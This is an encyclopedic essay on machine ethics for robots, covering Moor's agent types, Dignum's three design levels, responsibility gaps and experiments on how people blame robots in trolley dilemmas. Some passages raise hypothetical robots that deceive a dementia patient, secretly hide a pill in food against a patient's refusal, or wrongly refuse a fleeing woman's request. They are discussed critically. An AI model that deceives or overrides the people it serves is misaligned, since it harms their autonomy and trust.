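# Formal ethics for intelligent robots, and ethics by, in and for design

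## Background on robots, machine ethics and the three design phrases

Formal ethics for robots is the attempt to state ethical principles precisely enough for a machine to apply them and for people to check that it has. It belongs to machine ethics, a field that philosophers and computer scientists have shared since the early 2000s. It concerns robots that choose many of their own movements, such as hospital delivery carts, cars, household machines and powered limbs. Besides putting principles inside the machine, the proposal requires people to choose those principles, test the result and take responsibility for it. In 2018 the computer scientist Virginia Dignum named the parts ethics by design, ethics in design and ethics for design.

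### Robots that act alone and robots that learn

The current edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Engineers can judge the degree of autonomy for a particular application by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people.

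An autonomous robot senses, decides and acts physically without a person choosing each action. A robot vacuum cleaner is an everyday example. Once someone presses a button, it senses the walls and chair legs, picks a route and drives it. "Autonomous" here means less than the word may suggest, since the owner still sets the task and the machine needs no wishes of its own.

In a semi-autonomous robot, a person makes part of the decision. For example, the user of a powered wheelchair may steer with a joystick while the chair brakes by itself in front of a door frame. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), the draft of the next edition, describes a mode like this, in which the robot's program and the person's inputs determine the motion simultaneously and either can override the other. In the draft's examples, the person can override the program when steering, and the program can override the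 person to avoid a collision. People also call a machine semi-autonomous when it and its user take turns, as when a driver lets the car handle the motorway and takes over in town. The person has more control in teleoperation, operating the robot in real time from somewhere else, as bomb-disposal teams do.

The ISO draft does not define learning, so the term needs a definition from another source. A robot learns when data or experience changes how it will behave later, without a programmer rewriting its instructions. A vacuum cleaner learns in a limited way if it records which rooms are usually dirtiest and starts with those. A robot can be highly autonomous without learning, as a warehouse cart with a fixed program may be. A robot can also learn without being autonomous, for example when a remotely controlled arm makes no decisions but records its operator's movements as training data. Many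 robots learn only in the laboratory, and the manufacturer freezes what they have learned before sale. Others keep adapting in the customer's house, where their behaviour may no longer match what the manufacturer tested.

Robots of all these sorts now work among people in large numbers. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a press release from the industry's umbrella body, the International Federation of Robotics, reports that suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly for household work. They also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. The figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are presumably higher. The figures also do not measure how much the machines decide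 for themselves. The federation notes that most humanoids in use have specialised jobs and often need a human teleoperator.

### Machine ethics, robot ethics and Moor's four kinds

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves behave ethically. Robot ethics is the study of how people should design, use and treat robots. For example, machine ethics covers whether a care robot should insist, leave or tell a nurse when a patient refuses a pill it has brought. The hospital's decision to replace a night nurse with the robot is a question for robot ethics.

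Not everyone follows this usage. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü's 2012 article "Robots: Ethical by Design" treats robot ethics as the wider field, which draws on both machine ethics and engineering ethics. Engineering ethics puts the responsibility on engineers, and the hope is that they will keep full control of what they build. The Dartmouth philosopher James Moor wrote "robot ethics" where most people would write "machine ethics", and he counted software as a robot.

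Moor's classification of machines, the most familiar in the field, sorts them by how ethics enters into what they do. He published it in 2006 and restated it twice in the next three years.

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Examples in Moor's 2009 magazine article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar's camel races. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically as safety or security features, so that it does the right thing in a fixed situation. For example, aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot when the ground is near, and a cash machine checks the account and pays out the right amount.

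An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the ethically relevant facts in a variety of situations, apply general principles to them and work out a reasonable answer when the principles conflict. Moor says it acts "from" ethics and not merely "according to" it. A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

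Machines can be bad in the same ways. Moor's example of an implicit unethical agent is a computer that a virus has configured to send spam. He also imagined a date-comparing program that stored years as two digits. It worked until the end of 1999 and did damage from then on, though nobody had changed its code.

A hospital delivery cart could belong to any of the first three kinds. If it blocks a stretcher's way in a corridor, it has an ethical impact. If its makers gave it a bumper that cuts the motor on contact, it is also an implicit ethical agent. To be an explicit ethical agent, it would need to represent internally that the patient in the corridor has a stronger claim to the space than the laundry, and use that representation to choose where to go.

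Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ones were out of reach, at least for the time being, and implicit ones were not enough for increasingly autonomous machines. He argued by analogy with chess that a machine could reason about ethics without being conscious. A chess program has no awareness of the game, yet it plays well because it receives the right information and processes it in the right way. But chess has a settled criterion of winning, so it is much less obvious than Moor's short treatment suggests that ethics resembles chess in this respect.

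The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not sharp either. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference may sometimes be one of degree, and counted a machine as explicit if it has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. He proposed testing such a machine's competence by comparing its decisions with people's or, better, by asking it for its justifications and judging those. This test looks less demanding now than it did in 2007, because a language model can produce a persuasive justification for almost any decision. Moor also cautioned that competence does not settle whether a robot should make the decision. For example, a person would be right to want to choose her own next meal even if a robot might choose it very sensibly.

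Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. If that is correct, it is misleading to say that the cart did right or wrong, and that judgement should apply instead to the people who built it and sent it down the corridor. Moor's classification nevertheless remains in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

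### What "formal" means, and three theories to draw on

For robots, a rule is formal when it is precise enough for a machine to apply it and for people to check the outcome. "Be gentle near people" is too vague for either. "When a person is within one metre, move the arm no faster than 250 millimetres a second" is precise enough, provided that the robot's sensors can find people and measure distances. The ISO draft gives this speed as the limit for a robot arm in its "reduced speed" safety function. A formal rule can be a logical formula, a table of permitted actions or a method for scoring outcomes. Language models now allow machines to interpret ordinary text as well, but it is harder to predict how a robot will interpret it.

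The philosopher Harry Gensler set out a different "formal ethics" in books published in 1990 and 1996. It is a logical system for studying the form of ethical principles, such as the demand to judge similar cases alike, and it leaves their content open.

The content usually comes from one of three traditions in moral philosophy. In duty-based ethics, or deontology, whether an action is right depends on whether it respects duties such as keeping promises, even when breaking a promise would have better results. In consequence-based ethics, of which utilitarianism is the best-known version, it depends on the good and harm the action causes. In virtue ethics, which starts from character, it depends on what an honest or kind person would do.

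*how ethical is your ethical robot*, an article on the robotics website Robohub, concludes that engineers can see how to make a consequence-based robot but would find it much harder to make one that follows duties or virtues. That may be too pessimistic about duties. "Never enter an occupied bathroom" is a duty, and it needs only a short piece of code once the robot can tell whether anyone is inside.

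### From Asimov's laws to Dignum's three levels

The idea of giving robots rules began in fiction. Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround" set out three laws of robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, unless doing so breaks either of the others. The laws thus form a strict ranking. Asimov's robots consult them before acting, which makes them explicit ethical agents in Moor's terms.

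Asimov's laws work badly as a practical code of conduct. Moor pointed out that a robot following the First Law might have to leave its owner and roam the world preventing harm to strangers, and that a robot assistant might obstruct many of its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk. Both problems come from the clause that forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. A ban only on injuring people would avoid them, but it would also permit a robot to watch someone drown.

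The science journalist Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987. He argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to, so people should think about those values explicitly. Researchers took up the subject in earnest only in the 2000s. "Towards Machine Ethics" appeared at a 2004 workshop of the AAAI, the American society for artificial intelligence research. In autumn 2005 the society held a symposium on machine ethics, where researchers met for the first time to discuss how to build an ethical dimension into autonomous systems. Moor published his four kinds in 2006. A year later, an article in *AI Magazine* showed that, at least in one narrow domain, a program could extract an ethical principle from examples of ethical judgements and then act on it. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines*, the first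 book on the subject to reach a wide readership, came out in 2009. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million in grants for university work on the ethics of autonomous robots.

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, two computer scientists at Mälardalen University in Sweden, surveyed the machine ethics literature and concluded that ethical robots are possible and desirable, and that their moral capacities should grow with their autonomy and intelligence. They used "ethical by design" to mean that engineers build moral behaviour into the artefact.

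Dignum set out the three levels in 2018, in her introduction to a special journal issue on ethics and artificial intelligence. *Ethics by design* is the technical work of making ethical reasoning part of an autonomous system's behaviour. *Ethics in design* is the set of engineering and regulatory methods for analysing and evaluating a system's ethical implications as it joins or replaces existing social arrangements. *Ethics for design* covers the codes of conduct, standards and certification meant to keep developers and users honest as they research, build, use and manage such systems. Elsewhere in the same text she calls this third level "ethics for designers", which is perhaps the clearer name.

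For the hospital cart, ethics by design is the software that makes it give way to the stretcher. Ethics in design would include asking nurses and patients beforehand what they need from the cart. Ethics for design would include the professional code that binds its engineers and the certificate the hospital asks for before buying it.

The levels depend on one another. Dignum noted that the papers on ethics by design assumed that designers already had a clear, consistent and shared set of principles. That is a large assumption, and only work at the other two levels could supply such a set. The boundaries between the levels are also unclear. Dignum classed as ethics by design a proposal by Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz for systems that continually test their own decisions in a simulated world. Testing would seem to belong with the methods of ethics in design, but she apparently put the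 proposal under ethics by design because the machine runs the tests itself as part of its normal operation.

Many later authors use "ethics by design" more broadly than Dignum did, to mean the whole practice of bringing ethical principles into a development process. This broader sense covers most of what she called ethics in design and may leave out the machine's own reasoning. A company can follow it by holding interviews, risk reviews and user trials, and still sell a robot that does no ethical reasoning.

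## Why a learning robot might need explicit ethical rules, and why some disagree

Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a robot that does no ethical reasoning of its own is good enough. People who want more from robots that learn rely on an argument like this:

1. Some robots act at moments when no person is deciding for them.
2. A robot that learns may then do things its makers did not foresee.
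3. Some of those actions affect people in ways that matter morally.
4. Therefore the robot itself must contain ethical limits, in a form that people can inspect.

### The premises and the conclusion

*Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan) defends machines that make ethical judgements, and returns throughout to the case of a self-driving car in the last second before a crash, when bringing in a person would take too long. But many machines in life-and-death settings decide nothing. Corti, for example, is a program that listens to emergency calls, estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech, and gives the estimate to the operator, who decides what to do. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) uses Corti to distinguish a machine that is merely present in a morally serious situation from one that people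 have given a moral role. The premise that robots must make ethical decisions themselves therefore holds only where people have chosen to leave a decision to the machine. A hospital could keep such decisions with a person by sending a porter along with every delivery cart, although it would then lose most of the benefit of the cart.

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü point out that only very simple machines do just what their programmers told them to do. Robots that keep adapting after sale will do things their programmers did not specify, and even a robot that stopped learning in the laboratory will meet combinations of people, furniture and lighting that no test included.

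But unforeseen behaviour is harmless in some places. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know which move it will make next, but it can only place stones on a board. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that people should restrict where unpredictable machines work, which Robbins later called "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink might hit somebody with its arm. For a self-driving car, the box would be a zone with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that such zones would leave people everywhere else with human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that an animal could still get in or a car break down in front of another. Envelopment seems a good answer for a warehouse, but a robot that helps someone out of bed has to be close to that person. AlphaGo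 also gives some support to the case for explicit rules, because it chooses only among legal moves, so a rule limits whatever it has learned.

Nearly everyone accepts that some of a robot's actions matter morally, but they disagree about which. Scheutz has argued that almost any everyday decision can become a moral one, because acting or failing to act may harm somebody. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that by this standard industrial robots would need moral reasoning, and so would phones and fridges if the misuse of personal data counts as harm. Formosa and Ryan agree with them that a toaster needs only to work safely. The argument for explicit rules still holds if the objection is right, because it requires only that some actions matter morally, but it then applies to fewer robots than it would under Scheutz's standard.

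Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion on their own. They show that something must limit the robot, but that could be a bumper that cuts the motor. They do not show that people must be able to read the limits. Formosa and Ryan count a neural network that has learned from ethical examples as a possible explicit ethical agent. Such a network would put ethics inside the robot, but people could find out what it had learned only by testing it. The demand for inspection therefore needs a separate argument, and the best one is probably that people can correct what they can read. For example, a hospital that can read its cart's rule about giving way to stretchers can notice that the rule leaves out wheelchairs.

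### Whether safe robots are enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that people have always dealt with dangerous technology by adding safety features or limiting its use. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and people don't take chainsaws into daycare centres. Machine ethicists, they say, are the first to propose moral reasoning instead. They define an *artificial moral agent* as a robot that reasons morally without a person's input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. In their view, makers who only want to prevent a robot from causing harm should call it a safe robot. They asked for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, so that academics could study the issues first.

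Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which a robot could be perfectly safe and still fall short ethically. A robot that only avoids doing harm will not rescue someone from a river. A robot that hands out scarce medicine has to put one patient's safety before another's. A robot designed only for safety might press a patient to take her pills after she has decided not to. They add that in all three situations the robot needs ethical judgement only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

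That condition excludes many cases. A robot that has brought a pill usually has time to call a nurse. Crash dilemmas leave no time, but better brakes and sensors would prevent many of them. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky made a similar point in 2017 about a simulated guard robot that could not stop everyone from falling into a hole. They said a more capable robot, rather than a more ethical one, would solve the problem. Formosa and Ryan reply that even a very capable robot will sometimes be unable to save everyone.

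The best cases for explicit rules are probably small, frequent decisions. A delivery cart meets stretchers, visitors and patients on crutches all day, and no hospital would pay someone to decide each time who goes first. When a patient refuses a pill, even calling the nurse raises an ethical question, since the patient may not want anyone to report her refusal.

Designers could settle such conflicts in advance with fixed code and call the result safety, so the two sides disagree partly about words. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), who replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, also count machines that are only implicitly ethical as artificial moral agents. By that definition, the safe robot that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend is already one. Formosa and Ryan keep the term for Moor's explicit and full ethical agents.

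Some objections to explicit rules apply whatever the robot is called. One is that a machine that refuses immoral requests may refuse wrongly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a car with a built-in breathalyser that will not start for a woman who has been drinking and is trying to escape a violent partner. Formosa and Ryan answer that this car does no ethical reasoning, and that one able to take her danger into account might do better. They are right about the car, but a machine that can make exceptions can also make them when it shouldn't.

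Machine ethicists often count consistency as an advantage of robots over people, but Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is good only if the machine's moral principles are correct. A thousand robots with the same mistaken rule would all make the same mistake. They also see a contradiction in arguing that robots need ethics because robots are unpredictable and then promising that the public will trust them. Formosa and Ryan largely concede this, accepting that greater autonomy may make a robot less predictable and that a care robot might even deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

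Critics add that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them, that morality may not fit into rules at all, and that someone could easily reverse the rules once installed. Formosa and Ryan treat most such worries as reasons to be careful about where to use these robots, not to give up building them. This is a sensible reply to the worry about lost skills, because that risk depends on how much people leave to machines. It is less convincing about mistaken rules, because a bad rule can do harm wherever a robot follows it.

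### Who answers for what a learning robot does

Good rules would not settle who is responsible when a learning robot causes harm. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that sometimes nobody is. People traditionally hold the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does. But if the machine goes on learning, for example through a neural network, neither can predict its behaviour, so people cannot rightly hold them responsible for it. Matthias thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

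The argument is too quick, because people can be responsible for an action they could not predict. A manufacturer that sells a robot knowing that its behaviour will change in the customer's house can foresee surprises, even if it cannot tell which ones. Marino and Tamburrini made a related objection, comparing engineers with parents, who may have to answer for damage their child does if they failed to supervise the child, even though they did not control the child's actions.

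Formosa and Ryan use the similar example of a dog owner and see the gap as a practical problem that regulation can solve. They cite, for example, a proposal to require every user of a self-driving car to pay a tax or take out insurance. They admit that this would not satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished, a problem that the philosopher John Danaher calls the "retribution gap".

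Explicit rules would probably narrow the gap but not close it. If a cart followed a bad rule, investigators could find out who had approved it, and if it broke a good one, they could look for a fault in its sensors or software. They would have less evidence to work with if the cart had acted on a habit it picked up in the corridors.

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü adopt a pragmatic view of responsibility from the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Strawson, in which a group assigns responsibility to encourage good behaviour in future. On this view, a machine can have a share of responsibility, which they call *functional responsibility*, provided it can perform a task and assess the outcome. The classical view limits responsibility to those who can intend an action and deserve blame for it.

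How much ethical competence a machine needs depends on its autonomy and intelligence. Artificial morality, defined as the ability to behave in ways that would require morality in a person, also comes in degrees matched to these traits. For example, software that trades stocks needs little beyond the norms of honest trading, while a robot that moves freely among people needs much wider ethical competence.

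On this account, the robot's share of responsibility does not reduce that of the designers, manufacturers, maintenance staff and users in the same network. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü cite a draft code by a committee of fifty people gathered by the computer scientist Keith Miller. Its first rule makes the people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. This rule is harder to apply when the artefact learns, because its effects are harder to foresee.

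Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü model the network on the *high-reliability organisation*, a complex and risky institution that nevertheless operates safely, such as those in aviation, healthcare and the nuclear industry. Each member is responsible for different tasks. When something goes wrong, members report it openly, ask what failed before they ask who was at fault, and change the procedure to prevent a repeat. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü conclude that it matters little that nobody can punish a robot, because reprogramming it is the solution if that makes the system safe. In a hospital that worked this way, a nurse who saw a cart block a stretcher would report it, a technician would examine the cart's records, and the manufacturer would correct the rule in every cart it had sold.

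The comparison suits hospitals better than homes, because a hospital has reporting procedures and trained staff, while a family with a household robot has neither. The model is also more useful for preventing accidents than for deciding what anyone owes their victims.

*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, restated the view. Its main addition is the concern that machines may decide faster than people can supervise them. It therefore recommends redundancy, a standard method in safety-critical engineering. Additional AI systems would monitor the original one in real time and alert human operators to unusual behaviour. In critical situations, several systems would share a decision so that no single system made it alone.

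The preprint also describes a design by Basti and Vitiello that lets people inspect a learning machine's decisions. The machine first learns under ethical constraints. A separate logical component, the Ethical Reasoner, then checks each decision against a set of rules before the machine acts. People could follow this component's reasoning even if the learned part remained opaque. However, the preprint's example is automated trading, where the relevant facts are already data. A robot would first have to get such facts from its surroundings, for example by recognising a stretcher.

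Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues make the machine responsible for carrying out its tasks ethically, but leave ultimate responsibility for the whole system with people. Both can be true only if "responsible" means something weaker for the machine. Asaro's *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006) also places robots on a continuum between amoral things and full moral agents, and compares the middle of that continuum to childhood. But Asaro warns that people will be tempted to credit robots with moral agency too early, and so avoid responsibility for what they do through robots.

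### Learning social norms and acting for reasons

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers wants robots to learn, much as children do, how to behave. In *Beyond Asimov* (Robohub, 2016), he argues that robots which take part in society must follow its norms. These include laws against stealing and driving on the wrong side of the street, and informal expectations such as helping when the opportunity arises. Simple rules would handle situations that need an immediate response, as when a child runs into traffic. If feedback from people or further deliberation later shows that the response was wrong, the robot should improve the rule. To do this, it must be able to explain its decisions and understand criticism of them.

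Kuipers thinks that a robot has to earn trust slowly, through experience in a wide range of situations, and that people should be cautious about how much power they give it. A single bad decision may destroy that trust. He also notes that robots of one kind may be exact duplicates, in which case they could share the trust any one of them earns or loses. He distinguishes good behaviour from moral responsibility. People expect children, animals and corporations to behave as well as they can, but only competent adults can take full responsibility.

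The article lists desirable properties and does not describe a working system. Its robot would have explicit rules at any given moment, so Kuipers agrees with the argument's conclusion, but the rules would keep changing. An inspector who approved them would have to inspect them again after they changed. A manufacturer could avoid this by checking each proposed change before the robot used it, but the robot would then learn more slowly.

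John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University makes a bolder claim in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018). He defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes or algorithms and by reasons that the agent itself could give. A man who holds his breath to stop his hiccups is acting, because he has a reason as well as a physical explanation. A mosquito's bite has only the physical explanation. For Hooker, a being is autonomous if it can act in this sense.

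The next step, from Immanuel Kant, is that a reason that justifies an action for one agent must justify it for every agent to whom the reason applies. Suppose someone lies simply because it is convenient. If everyone with that reason lied, nobody would believe the lies and they would stop working. The liar's reasoning therefore undermines itself, and Hooker says that incoherent reasoning cannot explain an action. It follows that unethical behaviour is not really action, and that a truly autonomous machine is ethical.

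Hooker describes a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are beginning to rust and that the mechanic told it to avoid water until it had a protective coating. If it can routinely give such answers, the owner may reasonably regard it as an agent. The owner then has duties towards it too, and must not throw it away merely because a newer model has come out.

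Under Hooker's definition, a burglar's wrongdoing cannot count as action, though most people would say that a burglar acts, and acts wrongly. Because Hooker's conclusion depends on this definition, it gives little assurance about robots that are autonomous in the engineers' sense. A robot that wrecks the living room is not autonomous in Hooker's sense, but it has still done the damage. The theory is more useful as a design goal. Hooker suggests training a neural network to produce reasons for its output and then testing those reasons against explicit, very general ethical rules. The tests would work only if the stated reasons were the ones that actually guided the robot, a difficulty that Moor's test of justifications shares. Hooker says that such machines would be the best kind to have, but not that people should build them.

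### Objections to treating robots as moral agents

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wants designers to avoid making machines to which their owners have duties. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that people own robots and are responsible for their existence and abilities, so designers should deliberately make robots that serve people and are not moral agents. She later warned that people may blame a robot when they should blame its developers or owners, and that it would be wrong to make something that could suffer.

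Formosa and Ryan reply that these concerns apply mainly to conscious machines. They imagine a simple self-driving car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is unavoidable, swerves to where there are fewer. The car would follow an explicit ethical principle, whether or not the principle is a good one, and it would have no moral status that stopped its owner from using it as a tool. Formosa and Ryan also say that the possibility of conscious machines suffering is a reason to treat them well, as it is with children, but does not show that nobody should make them. This reply is weaker, because a company that wants to sell household help can choose a design that cannot suffer.

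The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey argues that robots lack the biological basis of moral concern, which is found in living creatures that can suffer and care for one another. She would rather people spoke of safe robots than of ethical ones. Noel Sharkey has called the word "moral" a linguistic "trojan horse" when people apply it to machines, because it brings in human concepts that have no part in how a computer works. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree and add that using the word encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them.

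Formosa and Ryan answer that even if people need emotions to make good decisions, other decision-makers may not, and that software could perform the function of guilt without feeling anything. This may show that a robot could decide well, but not that it would be a moral agent, which is the description Amanda Sharkey objects to. A cart that follows a written rule to give way to stretchers does not need to care about the patients, as long as the people who wrote the rule cared about them.

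The best-known official statement that only people are responsible comes from the United Kingdom. In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds research, helped to bring together a group of experts who drew up five principles of robotics:

- Robots are tools, and nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
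- Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
- Robots are products, so their design should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, and it should be obvious that they are machines.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

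The principles are rules for the people who make and use robots, whereas Asimov's laws are rules for the robots themselves. The principles conflict with Hooker's theory, in which a robot can be an agent with duties of its own, and are in some tension with the idea that a robot can have functional responsibility. But they do not forbid a manufacturer to put ethical rules into its product. Bryson and the roboticist Alan Winfield were in the group that wrote the principles. Winfield has since experimented with robots that try to keep others from harm, and he joined Fossa and colleagues in replying to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. His later work is consistent with the principles, because the manufacturer of a cart with an explicit rule about stretchers is still responsible for both the cart and the rule.

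## Which human ethics a robot should follow

Anyone who wants to put ethical rules into a robot must first decide where the rules should come from, and the usual answer is human ethics. Thomsen (2019) says in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence, Ethics for All* that the best available starting point is the concepts people developed for dealing with one another, but that not every human rule will suit dealings between people and robots. For a robot, following human ethics could mean obeying the law, doing what most people approve of, or applying a moral theory that stands up to criticism.

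### One refused pill and three different orders

Suppose a care robot brings a heart pill to a patient of sound mind, who refuses it and asks the robot not to tell anyone. In most countries an adult who understands the consequences may refuse treatment, and hospital staff may not tell her relatives without her consent. A robot that obeyed the law would record the refusal for the staff treating her and leave. If a survey found that most local people wanted the robot to phone the patient's daughter, a robot that followed the majority would make the call. A robot built on a simple version of utilitarianism would hide the pill in the patient's yoghurt if the pill was likely to save her life and she would never find out.

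A duty-based theory would rule out giving her the yoghurt because that would deceive her. Many utilitarians would also reject it, since patients who heard of the practice would stop trusting their food. So even "apply a defensible moral theory" is not a definite instruction for the robot until someone has chosen the theory and worked out what it implies.

The law is better as a minimum for a robot's ethics than as the whole of them. It is practical to use because it is public, courts settle disputes about it, and the manufacturer has to obey it anyway. But no statute covers most of what a delivery cart does in a corridor, and some laws are wicked. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 obliged citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and a robot that followed the law would have helped.

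### Whether people judge robots by human norms

Psychologists have tried to find out what most people would approve of, usually with versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to kill one person to save several. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. In their story, a train without brakes in a coal mine is about to crash and kill four miners. A repairman, or in the other version a state-of-the-art repair robot, can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one miner who cannot hear it coming. Participants expected the robot to switch the train more strongly than they expected the repairman to, and they blamed the robot more for failing to do so.

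This result became well known as evidence that people want robots to be more utilitarian than humans, but the later evidence is less clear. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) distinguishes *norm judgements*, about what someone may or should do, from *blame judgements*. People can make a norm judgement before anything happens, while a blame judgement comes afterwards and also takes account of the person's reasons and whether they could have acted differently. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the 127 responses to the first of the 2015 experiments and found that 73.5% of participants thought the switch permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the man, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also mention later American replications, unpublished at the time, in which the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable.

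Their own first experiment put the mine story to 503 people in Japan, of whom 64.7% thought the switch permissible for the robot and 54.8% for the man. Their second experiment used a more gruesome choice, in which stopping the train meant opening a chute through which a worker would fall to his death. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans recruited online. The Americans made almost no distinction, with 54.8% permitting the robot to open the chute and 56.8% the man. Among the Japanese, 50.6% permitted the robot but only 39.7% the man. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this difference. One theory holds that people in Japan are more reluctant to sacrifice someone because they tend to keep the same social relationships for life, and that reason does not apply to a robot.

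Blame followed a more consistent pattern. In the second experiment, participants marked their blame on a sliding scale. On average, they gave the robot 42.4 and the man 41.2 for opening the chute, but 23.7 and 14.3 for doing nothing. The pattern did not differ significantly between the two countries, though the American sample was too weak to establish it on its own. The agent's decision had a small effect on the robot–human difference in blame, averaging a quarter of a standard deviation across a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants. People may blame the repairman less for doing nothing because they can easily imagine themselves in his position and excuse him for freezing, but find this harder with a robot.

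These averages leave out many people. In the second experiment, a quarter of the Americans who read about a robot, and almost a fifth of the Japanese, rejected it as a target of moral judgement. Some wrote that it had no moral compass or that its programmers were to blame. Komatsu and colleagues removed these people before comparing the judgements. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the figures therefore describe only people who were willing to judge a robot, which would exclude anyone who shared Joanna Bryson's view of responsibility.

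People's judgments also depend on the details of the story. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the mine story, which 633 people read in the first of three studies. Depending on the version, the drawings showed a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary computer. The pattern of blame for the mechanical robot differed from that for the human, but the pattern for the humanoid robot did not. It would be strange if the right rule for a mine robot depended on how human it looked. The researchers had also found that the difference between robot and human could disappear if the text spoke of directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto the side rail.

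Other dilemmas have given other results:

- In *AI in the Sky*, an experiment about a drone strike, more than 80% of participants said that the agent should launch the missile, whether it was a human pilot or one of two artificial agents. They still blamed humans and machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a social structure that could justify his decision.
- Eight experiments with 3,752 people in *Innocence over utilitarianism* removed the option of doing nothing, so that the agent had to choose whom to rescue. Participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent accident victim than of one that saved the two people who had caused the accident. In a version at sea, as *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* notes in its review, people let a human lifeguard choose either.
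- The same review reports that people accept a decision to medicate a patient by force when a human makes it but not when a machine does, even if the circumstances and results are identical. They let both human and robot nurses disobey an order that would violate the patient's autonomy.
- One experiment even reversed the 2015 result. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants found an AI's actions in the trolley dilemma less permissible than a human's and blamed it more. When the dilemma involved a footbridge, there was no difference.

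*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a 2024 study in the United States, Japan and Germany, describes the evidence on blame as mixed and strongly dependent on context. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a blame bias against driverless cars in both people and language models. A company that used a language model to predict public opinion might therefore get answers that reflect the same bias.

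Some people would rather machines not make moral decisions at all. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies that found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war. It arises partly because people think machines lack a complete mind. Participants in a trolley experiment can express this objection only by rejecting the question.

For a designer, norm judgements are more useful than blame, because they concern what the robot should do. They suggest that people apply roughly the same norms to robots and humans in many life-and-death cases, although forced medication is an important exception for care robots. In the chute experiment, about half of the people thought it permissible for the robot to act, but people blamed it less for standing by than for acting, so a manufacturer that wanted only to avoid blame would build a robot that did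 nothing.

### The Moral Machine and the German rule

The largest attempt to collect moral opinions about machines was Moral Machine, an online game that the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. According to the magazine article *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, the game's creators wanted to know what human drivers would decide if they had time to react, and thought they could find people's values by asking a crowd. Each round showed a driverless car that could either stay on course and hit whatever was in front of it or swerve and hit something else. The potential victims varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they were crossing legally, and in whether they were people or pets.

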